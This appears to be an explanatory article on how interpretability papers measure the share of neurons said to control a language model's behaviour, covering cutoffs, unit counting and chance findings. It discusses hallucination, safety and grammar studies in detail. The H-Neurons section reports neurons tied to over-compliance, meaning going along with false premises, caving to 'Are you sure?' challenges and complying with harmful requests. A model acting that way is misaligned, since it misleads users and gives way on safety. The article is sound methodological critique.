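# Statistical robustness of claims that a small fraction of units controls a model's behaviour

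## How a localization percentage is produced and what it can mean

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Many papers in the field report that a very small share of these parts, or units, accounts for some behaviour of a language model, such as inventing facts, making verbs agree with their subjects or refusing a request. That share, the localization percentage, is the number of units a procedure selects for the behaviour (the selected set) divided by the number of units in the pool it selects from.

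A low percentage has practical appeal. If a few dozen neurons were responsible for a model's tendency to make things up, developers could monitor those neurons to catch false answers, or reduce their activity. But different procedures can produce the same percentage, and it can mean anything from a correlation between the neurons and the behaviour to the claim that nothing else in the network produces that behaviour.

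Researchers were reporting localization percentages before today's chatbots existed. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) trained a simple classifier to read a grammatical property from a model's internal values and ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier. It then found the smallest top-ranked group that let a retrained classifier come within half a percentage point of the accuracy achieved with all the neurons. For tagging parts of speech in BERT, an early language model, 400 of 9,984 neurons (4%) were enough. Recent papers report far smaller shares of far larger networks, and they usually also alter the selected units to see how the model's behaviour changes.

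### The units in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, known as the residual stream. A stack of layers then updates that list. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward network expands the list into a longer one, then compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation.

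Heads and feed-forward networks add their output to the residual stream, so each one's output becomes part of the input to every later component. Researchers can therefore also count connections, which are pairs of a sending and a receiving component, and can cut a connection while leaving both components in place. A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that is said to carry out a task. Other studies count individual weights, which are numbers learned in training and fixed afterward, or learned features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts.

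The quantity a percentage represents depends on the unit. The 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. Each neuron has three sets of 4,096 weights, two on its input side and one on its output side, so the feed-forward networks hold about 5.6 billion weights. In this model, 0.1% is about one head, 459 neurons or 5.6 million feed-forward weights. The meaning of "neuron" also varies. Durrani and colleagues used it for one entry in a layer's output, of which BERT has 768 per layer, so their 4% and a present-day 0.1% are percentages of different units.

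### From scores to a percentage

Most studies follow the same five steps.

1. Score every unit on every prompt. The score s(j, x) estimates how much unit j matters to the behaviour on prompt x.
2. Average over the N prompts: S(j) = (1/N) · Σ s(j, x).
3. Apply a cutoff. This may be a fixed number of top-ranked units, a minimum score, or a penalty that forces most units out.
4. Intervene on the selected set in the running model and measure the behaviour again.
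5. Divide the size of the selected set by the size of the pool.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal, physical and social reasoning. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and call for different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the paper multiplies the difference between its activations on the two prompts by a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that activation shifts the model's preference between the two answers. The product estimates how much that preference would change if the neuron's activation were replaced with its activation on the other prompt. Measuring each replacement directly would take a separate run per neuron, more than a million in a large model, whereas the gradients for all neurons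 can be computed at once. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation.

Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, then actually replaced those activations in six models. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different domain. The finding is the difference between those two drops. The researchers chose the 0.1% figure and repeated the analysis with values from 0.05% to 5%, so it is not an estimate of the share of neurons a model needs for a task such as arithmetic.

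Averaging can also hide units that affect the behaviour. A unit with a large effect on one prompt in fifty gets a modest mean score. If the scores are signed, a unit that promotes the behaviour on some prompts and suppresses it on others can average to zero. Such units fall below the cutoff, so the selected set is smaller than the set of units that affect the behaviour on at least one prompt.

### Ablation, patching and steering

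The intervention in step 4 is an ablation, which removes a unit's contribution in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling sets it to the value it had on some other input. These are different experiments because each passes different values to the rest of the network.

Patching replaces a unit's activation with its activation from another chosen run, and the researcher checks whether the output changes accordingly. Moving values from a run without the behaviour into a run with it shows whether the behaviour breaks, while moving them the other way shows whether the behaviour can be transferred. Han and colleagues' replacement is a patch of the first kind and also a form of resampling ablation.

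In steering, researchers raise or lower activations to get more or less of a behaviour. They either add a fixed vector to the residual stream or multiply selected activations by a factor. Multiplying by 0 is zero ablation. Large factors can push a unit to values it never reaches in ordinary use, so a response at three times the normal activation is weak evidence about what the unit does at its normal level.

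### Five claims that one number may stand for

If a paper reports that 0.1% of neurons are "responsible" for a behaviour, this could mean at least five different things. In the table, K is the selected set, and neutralising a unit means ablating it in one of the ways above.

| Claim | What it asserts | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The activations of K indicate whether the behaviour occurs | Accuracy of a classifier on new examples |
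| Influence | Changing K changes the behaviour | Any intervention on K, compared with the same intervention on other units |
| Sufficiency | K reproduces the behaviour without help from the other units | Neutralise everything outside K and check that the behaviour remains |
| Necessity | Without K the behaviour is lost | Neutralise K and check that the behaviour disappears |
| Uniqueness | No different set of similar size would do as well | Search for other sets that pass the same tests |

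Sufficiency, necessity, uniqueness and predictive accuracy are different properties, as a toy case shows. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each become active when a question contains a false premise, and a later layer produces the behaviour if at least one of them is active. Each neuron is then sufficient, but neither is necessary or unique, because the other can produce the behaviour alone. A researcher who ablates only A will see no change and may wrongly conclude that A has no role. If the later layer instead requires both neurons to be active, each is necessary and neither is sufficient by itself. Now suppose a third neuron, C, copies A's activation, but later layers ignore its output. C predicts the behaviour exactly as well as A does, so a classifier cannot tell them apart, but changing C has no effect on the behaviour.

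Papers also use "sufficiency" for a weaker test, in which the researcher patches only K into a run that lacks the behaviour and leaves the other units as they were. If the behaviour then appears, K can trigger it, but the other units may still do most of the computation that produces it.

The size of the selected set matters for both kinds of causal test. The whole network is trivially sufficient for everything it does, so sufficiency is informative only when K is small. Units can also appear necessary just because disabling them damages the model broadly. A model that can no longer write a sentence has lost every behaviour, including the one under study, so a necessity result needs evidence that other abilities survived. In practice, necessity is also a matter of degree. When Han and colleagues disabled neurons identified on one social-reasoning task, their models' scores on other social-reasoning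 tasks fell by 7.9 points. The corresponding drop for formal reasoning was 32.0 points. Both drops are clear signs of influence, but neither ability disappeared.

### A worked example: the H-Neurons study

In December 2025, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate, meaning give a fluent but false answer. The paper calls these H-Neurons and reports a causal link between them and what it terms over-compliance, a tendency to give the user an answer even when doing so sacrifices truth or safety. The study covers six open models, and several follow-ups have already appeared.

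The researchers took general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each. They kept only the questions that a model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, until they had 1,000 of each. GPT-4o, a separate language model, marked the words in each response that carried the factual answer. The filtering gives clean labels, but it excludes from the training set any question that a model gets right only some of the time.

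Each neuron then received a score called CETT, which compares what the neuron adds to its layer's output with the whole of that output:

CETT(j, t) = ‖h(j, t)‖ / ‖h(t)‖

Here h(t) is the vector of numbers that the feed-forward network produces at token t, h(j, t) is the part due to neuron j alone, and the bars denote length. Neuron j's part is its activation times its output weights, so a strongly active neuron with tiny output weights scores low. Gao and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the information flow attributable to the neuron. That description is loose because, although the parts add up to the whole as vectors, their lengths add up to at least the length of the whole and usually to more, so the scores of a layer can sum to well over 1. Two neurons that cancel each other out can both score high. The score also measures only a neuron's contribution to the layer's output,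 not its effect on the model's answer.

For every response the researchers averaged the scores twice, once over the answer tokens and once over all the others. This yields 4,000 training examples from 2,000 responses. Only the answer tokens of false responses count as positive; the other three groups are negative, which is meant to keep out neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary wording. (One displayed formula in the paper has the labels for true and false answers the other way round, but the text and the notes on the released code agree with the version given here.)

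A logistic regression then estimates the probability of a hallucination as σ(θ · x), where x holds the scores of all neurons, θ holds one weight per neuron, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The fit minimises the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λ · Σ|θ(j)|. Because this penalty grows in proportion to the size of each weight, it makes most weights exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

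The strength of the penalty, set by C = 1/λ, determines how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that maximised the sum of accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second term favours neurons that can be suppressed with little harm, so if suppressing H-Neurons later leaves the model's general knowledge intact, that is partly because they were selected for this property. The count also excludes neurons with negative weights, although the classifier's probability, as the paper defines it, depends on them too. The prediction may therefore depend on more neurons than the paper reports.

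The paper gives the shares per thousand neurons, and the counts are calculated from those shares and each model's layer sizes. The sizes for Gemma-3-4B come from *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, those for Gemma-3-27B from *Gemma explained* (2025) by Ji, those for Mistral-7B from *Mistral 7B* (2023) by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, and those for the Llama models from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Mistral-Small-3.1 builds on Mistral Small 3, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503 Overview* (2025), so the table uses the 40 layers of 32,768 neurons that Han and colleagues list for Mistral Small 3. The calculation assumes that the later Mistral and Llama releases kept their predecessors' layer sizes. The last column allows for rounding in the published shares.

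| Model | Neurons in the pool | H-Neurons per thousand | Approximate count | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 458,752 | 0.35 | 161 | 159–162 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,333,248 | 0.18 | 240 | 234–246 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 348,160 | 0.10 | 35 | 34–36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 0.02 | 9 | 7–11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,293,760 | 0.01 | 23 | 12–34 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1,310,720 | 0.01 | 13 | 7–19 |

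The headline figure of "less than 0.1%" is true of every row but too loose to describe any of them well. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1% would be 459 neurons, about fifty times the actual number. Mistral-7B has about 161 H-Neurons and Llama-3.1-8B about 9, although their pools are the same size. The two models may store the signal differently, or the search over penalty strengths may have selected a different strength for each. The percentages alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

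To test the prediction claim, Gao and colleagues ran the classifiers on fresh answers, sampled once per question, from TriviaQA and two datasets not used in training: NQ-Open, which contains search-engine questions, and BioASQ, which contains biomedical ones. They also used questions about invented entities. For a baseline, they built classifiers on randomly chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues report that the original H-Neuron classifiers beat this baseline by about 15 points of accuracy on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. These are useful margins, and they support the claim that H-Neurons carry more of the signal than randomly chosen neurons.

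The individual results are less even. On invented entities in Mistral-7B, the classifier built on random neurons was already right 80.9% of the time. Many neurons must therefore carry information that separates true from false responses there, so a high score for the H-Neurons on the same questions is weak evidence of localization. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons did worse than random ones, at 43.1% against 50.6%. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false answers, 43.1% is also worse than guessing. The decision threshold may be the cause, because the classifier was trained on data in which one example in four was positive, and a threshold that suits such data can work poorly on an even split. But this model also has only about nine H-Neurons, so a few poor choices among them could matter a lot.

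The researchers also applied the classifiers to the base models, the versions not yet trained to follow instructions. To avoid the threshold problem they used AUROC, the probability that a random false answer scores higher than a random true one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers scored well above that on all six models. The weights of H-Neurons had also changed less during instruction training than those of most neurons. In Mistral-Small, where this effect was strongest, H-Neurons averaged the 97th percentile for stability, but there were only about thirteen of them. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons arise in the first phase of training. The classifiers' performance on the base models is good evidence that the predictive signal dates from that phase.

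For the influence claim, the researchers multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model was generating text. At 0 the neurons are off, at 1 nothing changes, and at 3 they contribute three times their usual amount. A derivation in the paper shows that a neuron's CETT score grows almost in proportion to α as long as the neuron supplies only a small part of its layer's output. The derivation covers the score of one neuron at a time, so the effect of scaling the whole set together on the model's behaviour has to be tested by experiment.

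The researchers measured how often the model went along with prompts in four test sets: questions with false premises, passages containing fabricated information, challenges to a correct answer ("Are you sure?"), and 390 harmful requests. They report that H-Neurons promote compliance on all four. They had defined the neurons by a different measure, false answers to plain trivia questions. The results fit the interpretation that these neurons drive compliance, and that hallucination is a case of it, rather than only predicting hallucination. But this interpretation requires the compliance effect to be specific to these neurons.

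That last condition requires a random-unit control, in which the same factors scale an equal number of randomly drawn neurons. Gao and colleagues' methods section describes the scaling experiments in detail but mentions no such control. Without one, a rise in compliance at α = 3 could partly be a general effect of amplifying any part of the model threefold. Cavus and colleagues later ran a version of this control and found a small effect beyond that of random neurons.

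The study offers much less evidence on the remaining three claims. It does not test sufficiency in the strong sense, because no run neutralises the rest of the network while leaving the H-Neurons working. On necessity, Gao and colleagues write that simple suppression or amplification "proves insufficient for effective control", which is hard to reconcile with the set being necessary. On uniqueness, the notes to their code report that a classifier with a different penalty, which spreads weight over all neurons, is typically 1 to 3% more accurate, so some of the signal evidently lies outside the selected set. The re-test by Cavus and colleagues also suggests this. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found that classifiers trained in one field of knowledge, such as law or finance, did little better than chance in another, with an average AUROC of 0.563.

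## Cutoffs and counting: how the percentage depends on where the line is drawn

A localization percentage depends on the cutoff researchers choose, which determines the numerator, and on how they define a unit and limit the pool, which determines the denominator. Choices about either the numerator or the denominator can change the percentage tenfold or more for the same network.

### The recovery curve

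Suppose a researcher has ranked all the units by score. Let m(k) be a measure of the behaviour when only the top k units contribute to it, m(0) its value when none of them do, and m(full) its value in the model that shows the whole effect. The recovery curve is

E(k) = (m(k) − m(0)) / (m(full) − m(0))

The curve starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the top k units reproduce the whole effect. It can differ depending on whether the researcher neutralises the other units (the stronger test of sufficiency) or leaves them as they were (the weaker test).

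The first few units often have large effects and later ones add less and less, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. A simple formula with this shape is E(k) = k/(k + c), where c is the number of units that yields half the effect. Setting E(k) equal to a target q and solving for k gives k = c · q/(1 − q). A target of 50% therefore takes c units, 90% takes 9c and 99% takes 99c. With c = 50 and the 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the results are:

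| Share of the effect required | Units | Localization percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 450 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 4,950 | 1.1% |

Three papers could report these three percentages for the same behaviour in the same network, and all of them would be right.

The count is also more sensitive to measurement error when the target is high. On this curve, reaching 98% of the effect takes 49c units and reaching 99% takes 99c, so an error of one percentage point in the measured effect can double or halve the count. Near 50%, the same error changes the count by about 4%.

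The choice of cutoff can reverse which of two behaviours looks more concentrated. Suppose behaviour A follows the curve above, while behaviour B follows E(k) = 1 − exp(−k/150), which starts more slowly but has a shorter tail. At a target of 50%, A needs 50 units and B needs 104, so A looks more concentrated. At 90%, A needs 450 units and B needs 345, so B does. A paper that compares them at a single cutoff would not detect this reversal.

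### Four kinds of cutoff

Each cutoff corresponds to a point on the recovery curve, but researchers set most cutoffs without reference to the curve. The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number or share of the top-ranked units, as Han and colleagues did with 0.1%, so the researchers choose the percentage themselves.

A score threshold keeps every unit whose score exceeds some value. The count then depends on how the scores are distributed and has no fixed relation to the effect on behaviour. With a target effect, the researcher adds units until the behaviour recovers to a chosen level. This ties the count to the behaviour, but also makes it sensitive to the chosen level, as described above. With an L1 penalty, the researcher sets the penalty's strength, and the fit determines the number of units.

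### Safety neurons: one ranked list, several percentages

A study of safety training shows how much the results of these rules can differ on one set of scores. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons through which safety training makes a model's answers less harmful. They trained Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b to follow instructions, then made a second version of each by adding safety training. Their training method only rescales activations in the feed-forward layers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each neuron keeps its meaning across the two versions.

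Each neuron's change score is the root mean square difference between its activations in the two versions:

change(j) = √( average over tokens t of (a₁(j, t) − a₂(j, t))² )

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations in the first and second versions of the model when both process the same text. The text came from the first version's answers to 200 prompts, which supplied about 40,000 activations per neuron. The score measures how much a neuron's activity changed during safety training, not whether the change matters for safety.

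Chen and colleagues patched activations while the model was generating text. At each step, they ran the safety-trained version on the text so far, copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons into the other version, and used that version to generate the next token. A separately trained model then scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

Safety improved gradually as the researchers patched more neurons. At about 20,000, the instruction-following version had recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance, so they selected the top 20,000 neurons in all three models. The abstract describes this set as "about 5% of all the neurons". The last column of the table applies the formula for E(k) to the paper's average scores on Beavertails, its main test set.

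| Model | Neurons in the pool | 20,000 neurons as a share | Share of the safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 352,256 | 5.7% | 102% |
| Mistral-7b | 458,752 | 4.4% | 97% |
| Gemma-7b | 688,128 | 2.9% | 81% |

The three percentages differ only because 20,000 neurons are a different share of each model's pool. The last column shows that this number of neurons closed less of the gap in Gemma-7b, so a common target of 90% would have required more neurons there. This suggests that safety is less concentrated in Gemma-7b, even though its percentage is 2.9%, about half the 5.7% for another model.

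Gemma-7b also shows that "90% of the effect" can mean two things. Its score was −8.2 before patching, −12.6 after patching and −13.6 in the safety-trained version. Dividing −12.6 by −13.6 gives 93%, which matches the paper's description, but this ratio includes safety that the model had before patching. Patching closed 81% of the gap between the original score and the safety-trained score. On HarmBench, another of the paper's test sets, patching the 20,000 neurons closed between 71% and 82% of the gap, depending on the model.

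Chen and colleagues also ran a control in which they patched 20,000 randomly drawn neurons, matching the selected set's count in each layer. Patching the random neurons had no effect on safety. T-tests comparing the two kinds of patch gave p-values between about 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They also patched other blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect shrank quickly. When they repeated the training with five different seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 95%.

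These are good reasons to believe that the ranking picks out neurons that matter for safety. They are no evidence for the number 20,000, because the top 10,000 or the top 40,000 would probably have beaten random neurons as well. The paper in fact contains several other places to draw the line on the same ranked list for Llama2-7b:

| Cutoff | Neurons | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the neurons predicts unsafe answers with "relatively decent" accuracy | 150 | 0.04% |
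| Change score above 0.1 | 876 | 0.25% |
| The classifier's accuracy levels off | about 1,500 | 0.4% |
| Patching recovers over 90% of the safety score | about 20,000 | 5.7% |

(For the second row, the paper states a pool of 341,248 neurons, which corresponds to 31 of the model's 32 layers. The table uses the full pool throughout.)

The largest of these sets is more than 130 times the smallest. Part of the difference comes from what each set is claimed to do, since predicting unsafe answers takes far fewer neurons than restoring safe ones. A percentage for "safety neurons" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the claim, the target and the starting point.

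### Why an L1 fit cannot select many units

The H-Neurons count came from a classifier trained with an L1 penalty, which limits how many units a study can find. Such a classifier will normally give non-zero weights to at most as many variables as it has training rows. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, described this limit for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. In their genetics example, a dataset might cover many thousands of genes but fewer than 100 tissue samples. The lasso would then pick fewer than 100 genes, even if a disease involved 500.

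A best possible fit needs at most as many neurons as there are training rows. With n rows, each neuron's scores form a column of n numbers. Any n + 1 such columns are linearly dependent, so some weighted combination of them adds up to zero in every row. If a fit used n + 1 neurons, one could add a multiple of that combination to their weights without changing any prediction. Since the fit is already the best possible, a small step in either direction cannot lower the penalty, so the penalty must stay constant. One can keep going until some neuron's weight reaches zero. Repeating this removes neurons until at most n are left, and the result fits exactly as well as the original.

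This shows that a solution with at most n neurons always exists. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) showed that if the inputs come from a continuous probability distribution, the best solution is unique with probability one, so the fitted solution must have at most n neurons. The uniqueness result also holds for other differentiable, strictly convex loss functions, including the one used in logistic regression.

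Gao and colleagues had 4,000 training rows, so their method could select at most 4,000 neurons, whatever the size of the model. That is 1.1% of the neurons in Gemma-3-4B, 0.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17% in Llama-3.3-70B. If 1% of the neurons in the largest model (about 23,000) carried a signal about hallucination, the method would have found fewer than a fifth of them. A result of "less than 0.1%" is less surprising when the method could not have returned more than 0.17%.

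However, the exact counts are all far below the limit of 4,000, so they must have depended mainly on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers tuned separately for each model.

Penalty strengths are also hard to compare across models. If all the scores in one model were ten times smaller, its classifier would need weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty would be ten times larger too. Training set size also matters, because the prediction error is summed over rows and the penalty is not. Adding rows at a fixed setting therefore weakens the penalty relative to the error and tends to increase the number of neurons selected.

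The count fell in a re-test by Cavus and colleagues, who fixed the penalty setting at C = 1.0 instead of searching for it and labelled the training responses by a stricter rule. On TriviaQA they found 9 neurons in Gemma-3-4B, and 10 when they repeated the experiment, compared with about 35 implied by the original share. The count was lower even though they included neurons with negative weights, which the original study left out. They found 8 neurons with questions from BioASQ and 4 with NQ-Open. Because the labelling changed along with the penalty, the drop may not be due to the penalty alone.

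L1 percentages tend to fall as models get larger, because the pool grows while the number of training rows usually stays the same. From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, the number of H-Neurons rose from about 9 to about 23, but the pool grew fivefold, so the reported share halved. The smaller share is weak evidence that larger models concentrate the behaviour in fewer neurons. From the smaller to the larger Gemma model, the share increased along with the count, so the pattern is not universal.

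Researchers can remove the limit with the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed. It adds a second penalty on the squares of the weights. This is equivalent to running the lasso on a dataset with one extra artificial row per variable, so the fit can in principle select every variable. A simpler check is to refit the L1 classifier with more training rows and a range of penalties. If the number of selected neurons and the accuracy both keep rising with more data, the original count reflected the size of the dataset more than the organisation of the network.

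### When a cutoff overstates or understates concentration

A behaviour looks more concentrated than it is when the cutoff excludes the tail of the recovery curve. Low target effects, high score thresholds and strong penalties all exclude it. Each omitted unit may have a small effect, but there can be thousands of them, and together they may account for a large part of the behaviour.

The opposite error occurs when the cutoff keeps units that the behaviour does not need. This can happen with a generous round number, or with a target of 99% or more, where the last few points may require most of the selected units. A poor ranking also inflates the count. The top k units by score are rarely the best possible set of k, because there are too many combinations to test them all. The measured curve therefore lies on or below the best achievable one, and the count read from it is an upper limit on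 the size of the smallest set that would reach the target.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the ranking matters. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, such as by continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 others. They kept the top k neurons, set the rest to their average activations, and recorded how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. They call the resulting measure, E(k), faithfulness.

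The researchers ranked the same neurons in two ways. Integrated gradients averages a neuron's gradient over several steps between two inputs, ten in this study. RelP computes a single gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear operations with fixed multipliers for the input at hand. With RelP, about 200 neurons recovered nearly the whole effect, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well. The network and the behaviour were the same in both cases, so the count was larger partly because the ranking was worse.

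Averaging over all circuit sizes is one way to avoid choosing a cutoff. Arora and colleagues also report an average of this kind, from a public benchmark of circuit-finding methods that works with whole attention heads and feed-forward networks. The score is the area between the recovery curve and full recovery as circuit size goes from 0% to 100% of the model's connections, so a lower score is better. Randomly chosen connections score 0.74 on average.

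This score is fairer than an arbitrary cutoff, but it barely distinguishes between very sparse behaviours. For the curve k/(k + c), the score is about 0.001 if c is 0.01% of the pool and 0.007 if c is 0.1%. This tenfold difference in concentration changes the score only slightly because the region below 1% takes up only a hundredth of the axis. A plot of E(k) against the logarithm of k keeps that region visible.

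### Choosing the unit and the pool

Changing the unit can have a larger effect than changing the cutoff. In their main comparison, Arora and colleagues measured the same feed-forward layers at both the neurons' activations and the layers' compressed outputs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. The factor was similar in Gemma-2-2B.

A suggested explanation for the difference is that the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles. Each entry of the layer's output mixes contributions from all of its neurons. Earlier circuit studies often used these outputs as their baseline, which made neurons look like a poor unit of analysis.

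The gap is even wider in percentages, because Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 times as many neurons as output entries. A neuron count 100 times smaller than the count of output entries is therefore a share 350 times smaller. The computation is the same in both cases, so the smaller percentage does not mean that the behaviour is less distributed.

The next table shows how the pool alone affects the percentage. Each row expresses 100 units as a share of a different pool in Llama-3.1-8B. The rows that count positions assume a prompt of 20 tokens.

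| Unit | Units in the pool | 100 units as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1,024 | 9.8% |
| Attention head at one token position | 20,480 | 0.5% |
| Entry in a feed-forward layer's output | 131,072 | 0.08% |
| Feed-forward neuron | 458,752 | 0.02% |
| Gate or value channel of a neuron | 917,504 | 0.01% |
| Feed-forward neuron at one token position | 9.2 million | 0.001% |
| Feed-forward weight | 5.6 billion | 0.000002% |
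| Pair of neurons in different layers | 102 billion | 0.0000001% |

In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a value, each with its own input weights. A study that counts these two channels separately has twice as many units in total. If it selects only one channel of each relevant neuron, its percentage is half what it would be if the study counted neurons.

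Token positions can affect both the numerator and the denominator of the percentage. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two units. In their list of top units for sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three different words, so it counts three times. A circuit of 200 units may therefore contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons. In a six-token prompt, 200 units are 0.007% of all neuron-position pairs, whereas 200 distinct neurons would be 0.04% of the model's neurons. When a paper uses "neurons" for both, it is easy to divide a count of neuron-position pairs by the total number of neurons, or the reverse.

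The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of units, so the percentage depends heavily on which units a researcher includes before forming pairs. Arora and colleagues first narrowed the model down to its top 1,000 neurons, which gives at most 500,000 candidate connections. About 100,000 of these recovered over 80% of the effect. They call this 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of 500,000, so one of the figures must be imprecise. The same 100,000 connections would be about 0.0001% of all pairs of neurons in different layers. The behaviour can therefore look widely spread or extremely localized, depending on whether the pool was narrowed beforehand.

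When the units are learned features, researchers choose how many are in the pool. For Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues compared pools of about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer and found that circuit size did not depend much on the choice. Quadrupling the pool would therefore cut the percentage of features in the circuit to about a quarter of its value, with no change in the model.

### Units that a study keeps but does not count

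A selected set can also look small because the count leaves out other units that contribute to the behaviour. In a case study of questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. For the Dallas question, a score threshold then left 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They also found one neuron that, when scaled, could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Someone summarising this work could truthfully mention 1, 23 or 257 neurons, as long as they explained what each number refers to.

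Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) handle such units more systematically in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together, rather than starting from a behaviour. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by its estimated influence on the next token and kept the top five in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities.

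Seventeen neurons were each among the top five for more than 20% of all prompts. The researchers called these neurons "always on", removed them from the communities, and left them running during the sufficiency tests.

Those tests compare the model's predicted probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A community passes on a given prompt if three conditions hold for a chosen set of layers:

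1. Setting the community's neurons to zero changes the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Setting every other feed-forward neuron in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, changes it little (at most 0.2).
3. Setting everything but the always-on neurons to zero in those layers changes it a lot (at least 0.7).

The third condition ensures that the layers matter for the prompt. It also shows that the always-on neurons alone cannot produce the prediction.

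The paper's main example is a community of six neurons across six layers, which makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When they instead removed all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers except four always-on ones, the median was only 0.053.

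The community's six neurons make up 0.007% of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers. But ten neurons, or 0.012%, were running in the sufficiency test, because four always-on neurons were included. Leaving out the always-on neurons is reasonable if the aim is to find what is specific to this rule of grammar, but six is too low a count of what is sufficient, since no test shows that the six neurons are enough without the other four. The omission matters less in larger communities. The researchers allow up to 128 neurons per community, and even all 17 always-on neurons would add only 13% to a group of that size.

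Both numbers also leave out a much larger group of neurons. The test left intact all the attention heads and the 372,736 feed-forward neurons in the model's other 26 layers, so more than 80% of the model's feed-forward neurons were still working. The paper describes its communities as sufficient "within the layers they span". Without that qualification, a reader might think that six neurons can apply the rule alone.

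In the same example, the recovery curve is so steep that the cutoff hardly matters. On 100 prompts that the community had passed, the researchers tested all 64 subsets of its six members. The average divergence was 4.56 with no members active. Activating the strongest neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, adding a second reduced it to 0.07, and activating all six reduced it to 0.06. One neuron recovers 86% of the community's effect, and two recover more than 99%. The answers for targets of 90% and 99% are therefore both two neurons, whereas on the curve k/(k + c) they differ elevenfold. Two of the six neurons would also have been enough to meet the study's limit of 0.2.

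Because the method covers so many prompts, it can also measure how often a group of neurons of a fixed maximum size is enough. With at most 128 neurons per community, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. With at most 16, the figure was 6.7%. Requiring a single community to account for at least twelve layers reduced the 10.3% to 3.3%.

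Some of this coverage would arise without meaningful communities. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% for communities with shuffled members. The researchers also warn that their search may miss many sparse groups, so the remaining 90% of prompts do not necessarily depend on large numbers of neurons.

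## Searching hundreds of thousands of units: chance findings and reused data

Testing every unit in a large model will turn up many that seem related to a behaviour, even if none are. Gemma-3-4B has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. If a researcher tests each one for a correlation with some behaviour and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05, a neuron with no connection to the behaviour has a 5% chance of being kept. The p-value is the probability that such a neuron would show a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. If none of the neurons were connected to the behaviour, about 17,408 would still pass the test.

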